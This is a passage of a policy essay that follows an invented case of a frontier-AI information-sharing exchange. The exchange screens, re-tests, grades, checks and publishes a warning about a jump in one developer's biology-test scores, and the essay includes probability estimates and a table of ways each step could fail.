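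*AI Security Priorities* (2026) favours a dedicated body like the information-sharing centres other industries use for cyberattacks. It would need clear governance and would have to show its members that it was useful. The exchange in this example is a private body of that kind, with a government contact who receives the more sensitive details. Laws such as SB 53 would still apply, so notifying the exchange would not replace a legally required report.

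To reward participation, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information only with developers that contribute it. Applied strictly, this rule would deny information to a company that had found nothing to report. The exchange could instead count a member as contributing if it runs the quarterly tests and answers the coordinator's requests. The exchange should also warn outsiders about immediate dangers, because an uninformed company could cause the accident that members fear.

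Kolt and colleagues would also remove a developer's name from copies sent to rivals but let trusted government recipients see it. They admit that readers may still recognise a company from its tests, and in a group of six this is likely.

Legal protection can also encourage reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. For AI, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed letting companies share information about loss of control and about cyber or biological threats without breaching antitrust law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report that lawmakers had added the proposal to an annual defence bill. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed a waiver for its safety talks with rivals.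 The senators' exemption would probably cover A's notice as information about a biological threat, but it would not stop an injured person from suing A.

### How the coordinator screens it

The coordinator receives A's notice on 5 March, and two reviewers read it separately. INPO had thousands of reports to review, so it gave a second reading only to those the first reviewer had dismissed. An exchange with six members can read every notice twice.

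The reviewers start by asking whether the jump could be luck. If two models answer *n* questions each and get shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ right, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With 200 questions and scores of 41 and 68 per cent, this comes to about 4.8 points. The 27-point rise is more than five times as large, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. The calculation cannot rule out a leak, though. If the questions and answers had appeared on a website that A used for training, the model could have memorised them.

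The reviewers then ask whether other developers' models could plausibly have the same skill and how bad the consequences would be. If the danger were immediate, they would skip the remaining steps and telephone the other members and the government that day. Otherwise, they could file the notice, ask A for more information or request a re-test. *AI Security Priorities* calls for such escalation rules, and the coordinator should agree on them with members before the first notice arrives.

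In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that people are overwhelmed by reports that arrive without context or priority, and that a warning can fail to reach those who need it because nobody has the job of acting on it. The exchange would therefore need one named person at each company to act on warnings. For example, the coordinator might send those people a short notice on Tuesday 9 March and ask for re-tests by Friday 19 March.

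### Who tries to reproduce it

Re-tests cost staff time, so it is worth asking whether a single notice justifies them. Suppose that a warning sign is really there to be found in a given quarter, and that each of the six developers has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it. In a quarter with nothing to find, each has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If the six work independently and *p* is the chance for one developer, then

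chance that at least one reports = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶

chance that at least two report = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ − 6*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

The last row of the table adds a targeted re-test by the other five developers, who know what to look for. Each one's assumed chance of finding a real sign rises to 60 per cent, while the assumed chance of a false alarm stays at 5 per cent. The final column is based on the assumption that a real sign is present in one of every ten quarters.

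| When the exchange acts | Chance of acting on a real sign | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Share of actions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one report | 73.8% | 26.5% | 24% |
| After two separate reports | 34.5% | 3.3% | 54% |
| After one report, if two of the other five confirm it | 67% | 0.6% | 93% |

An exchange that waited for two separate reports before acting would miss almost two-thirds of the real warning signs. If it told every member to act on a single report, about three in four of its instructions would be mistaken, and members would soon stop following them. One report should therefore trigger a targeted re-test by the other members, and whether anyone has to act should depend on the results. This would lead to about one unnecessary round of re-tests a year for each kind of danger the exchange tracks.

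This conclusion holds only if the re-test is more likely than a routine look to find a real sign. If the other developers still had only a 20 per cent chance of finding one, the combined chance in the last row would fall from 67 to 19 per cent, and waiting for two reports would be better. A's notice must therefore explain how its testers ran the test, even though methods for drawing out a capability are among the more dangerous things to share.

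The calculation also assumes that developers make their mistakes independently, and they probably do not. They train on much of the same public text, so questions that leaked into A's training data may have leaked into everyone's. Some models learn from the answers of another company's model and may pick up its quirks. Several companies may buy tests from the same supplier and so share a faulty answer key. If all six developers always reached the same verdict, they would do no better than one, with chances of 20 per cent for a real sign and 5 per cent for a false alarm under either of the first two rules.

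Shared test methods do the most harm at the re-test. If half of all false alarms came from a flaw that the re-tests repeated, the exchange would act on a false alarm more than 13 per cent of the time, instead of 0.6 per cent. Shared methods can also hide a danger, because six teams that question the model in the same clumsy way may all conclude that it lacks the skill. The coordinator should therefore have someone write new questions, and at least one re-test should use a different method from A's.

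The re-tests have to establish whether A's result is real and whether other models have the same skill. If B's model has the skill because B trained it the same way, B's result is a correct warning about B's model, so similar training is not always a source of error. If C's model does badly, that is evidence about C's model but does not prove A wrong.

Only someone with access to A's model can answer the question about A. The cross-testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly negotiated would not have provided that access, because it covered only commercial models and A's model is unfinished. Outside evaluators who already work inside A, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, could test the model without giving a rival access.

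By Friday 12 March an outside team has written 200 new yeast questions and tested A's models on them. The old model scores 40 per cent and the new one 57. The rise is 17 points instead of 27, so leaked questions probably explain some of the original jump, but 17 points is still more than three times the standard error. The other members then test their latest models on the new questions. By 19 March B and D report rises of more than 15 points, C and E report nothing unusual, and F has not answered.

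### How the coordinator grades the lesson

Grading each lesson lets busy people see how much they need to do about it. INPO used to do this with its SERs and SOERs, and its present reports have four levels. The exchange needs one scale for all its members, since the federal guidance leaves each company to set its own. Three grades would be enough for six members.

| Grade | When the coordinator uses it | What members must do |
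|---|---|---|
| For information | Nobody has confirmed the finding, or it concerns one company's system only | Pass it to the team concerned |
| Advisory | Others have confirmed the finding in the reporter's model | Decide whether it applies and record why |
| Action expected | Two other members have found the same thing, or a confirmed finding could lead to mass casualties | Carry out the recommendations and reply by a fixed date |

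The second condition for the top grade matters because the number of confirmations measures only how widespread a capability is, and a single model could be dangerous enough to warrant that grade. The coordinator should decide the grade, since A, B and D would all prefer a mild one, but they should see the draft first and correct technical mistakes, as utilities did with INPO's reports.

A stronger grade of notice could require developers to pause. *Coordinated Pausing* explores a scheme in which all frontier developers would stop certain research and development when tests uncover sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This might be the right response to an extreme finding, but it would not fit well in an exchange of warnings. Testers would hesitate to send a notice that could halt work at six companies, including their own. The scheme would also need protection from antitrust law, as would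 any agreement on the pace of development. If governments or companies want such a scheme, they should run it separately and base it on the exchange's confirmed findings.

In the invented case, the coordinator had sent the first notice for information only. On Thursday 25 March, 23 days after A's test, it raises the grade to "action expected", because B and D have confirmed the finding. The lesson has three recommendations:

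- Test every new model on the new yeast questions before release, with its safeguards switched off.
- If the score has risen by more than 15 points, have biologists test whether the safeguards stop people from using the skill for harm.
- Search training data for test questions and keep the new ones off the public internet.

These apply to C and E as well, since their next models may have the skill. Each company decides how to search its data or strengthen its safeguards. Replies are due by Friday 23 April.

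### Who checks the action

AI incident reports are only weakly linked to fixes at present, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which asks for clearer connections between the reports and concrete measures to reduce risk. Wei and Heim also treat the report as only the first step, after which an organisation has to investigate and analyse the incident, change something and monitor whether the change works. They found that AI researchers had not yet agreed on methods for most of these steps.

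Members could check their own repairs, as they would under the SAFE draft. This is cheap, but a company can easily assume a problem is fixed because the form is filled in. Rivals have the skill to check one another's repairs but would see too much of one another's work. Outside evaluators are the best compromise, if the exchange chooses them and pays them from members' dues. If each company chose its own evaluator, a strict one might not be hired again.

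Someone also has to act when a check goes badly. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. They do not name a sum, but it would have to be large to matter to companies that spend billions on computing. For a regulatory scheme, they suggest that auditors help detect false reports and that the law punish negligent or deliberate ones. The exchange could also use INPO's cheaper method of telling all six chief executives which company had not replied.

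By 23 April every member except F has answered. The coordinator telephones F's chief executive, and F's reply arrives on 3 May. D's reply looks complete, and says that the model it released on 14 April scored only 38 per cent on the yeast questions. On 20 May the evaluators visit D, read the test records and find that D's staff had left the safeguards on, and that the model had refused to answer many of the questions. With the safeguards off, it scores 61 per cent.

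D then brings in biologists to test the safeguards, which it should have done before the release. Its customers have had the model for more than five weeks by the time the evaluators find the mistake. The check on a recommendation that applies before a release should therefore also come before the release, or at least a named executive should sign the result. Similarly, the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that companies start or resume training, testing or using AI agents only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

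### What the exchange publishes

The same guidance calls for companies to share incident details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. For an early-warning finding, the difficulty is mostly in deciding when publication is appropriate. Stanford CRFM notes that reporting a flaw before developers have fixed it is riskier when the flaw carries over from one AI system to another. If the exchange had published A's finding on 25 March, everyone would have learned which kind of skill to look for in the new models, including D's.

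The exchange could keep individual notices confidential but publish quarterly counts of notices, re-tests, grades, late replies and failed checks. Once members had acted on a lesson, it would publish the lesson without the questions or company names. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies similar criteria to governments, including whether reporting explicitly covers near misses and whether officials have published records of how they handled specific incidents since 2024.

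On Wednesday 30 June the exchange reports that it received one notice about laboratory skills in March and asked for five re-tests. Four arrived on time, and two confirmed the finding. Six members had to act. One replied late, and one had tested its model wrongly. The published lesson is that testers must switch off safeguards before measuring what a model can do. Universities and small developers can use that advice immediately, and it does not help criminals.

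### How each step could fail

An outsider cannot read the notices, but can compare the exchange's published figures with what companies, journalists and independent testers report.

| Step | How it could fail | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer skips the tests, or splits a rise of 27 points between two versions of a model | Its own published results show a jump in a quarter when the exchange received no notice |
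| Contents | The notice omits how testers drew out the skill | Re-tests confirm very few findings |
| Recipient | A notice waits unread, or somebody leaks it | The published delays grow, or details appear in the press |
| Screening | Reviewers dismiss a real warning | A later accident resembles a type of finding in the count of dismissed notices |
| Reproduction | Members do not answer, or all repeat the same faulty test | Few re-tests arrive on time, or the exchange withdraws lessons |
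| Grading | The coordinator avoids the top grade to keep members happy | Years pass without an "action expected" while outside testers keep finding serious problems |
| Checking | A company completes the form but not the repair | The same failure happens again at a company that said it had acted |
| Publication | Members press for vaguer summaries | Reports come late or drop figures that they used to include |

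These signs are indirect, and some would appear only after an accident. The hardest failure to detect is when a company runs the tests, sees a jump and neither reports nor publishes it, because outsiders then have nothing to compare.

The exchange could look for this with drills, which NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend for testing how companies detect and report incidents. With the agreement of a company's chief executive, the outside evaluators could secretly train a copy of one of its models on the yeast questions to make its score jump, then give the copy to the company's testers as an ordinary new version. The company would fail the drill if no notice arrived within four working days. Each year, the exchange could publish how many members passed, without naming them. Drills would catch a company whose testers had stopped looking or whose managers routinely held back findings, but not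 one that hid only its worst results.
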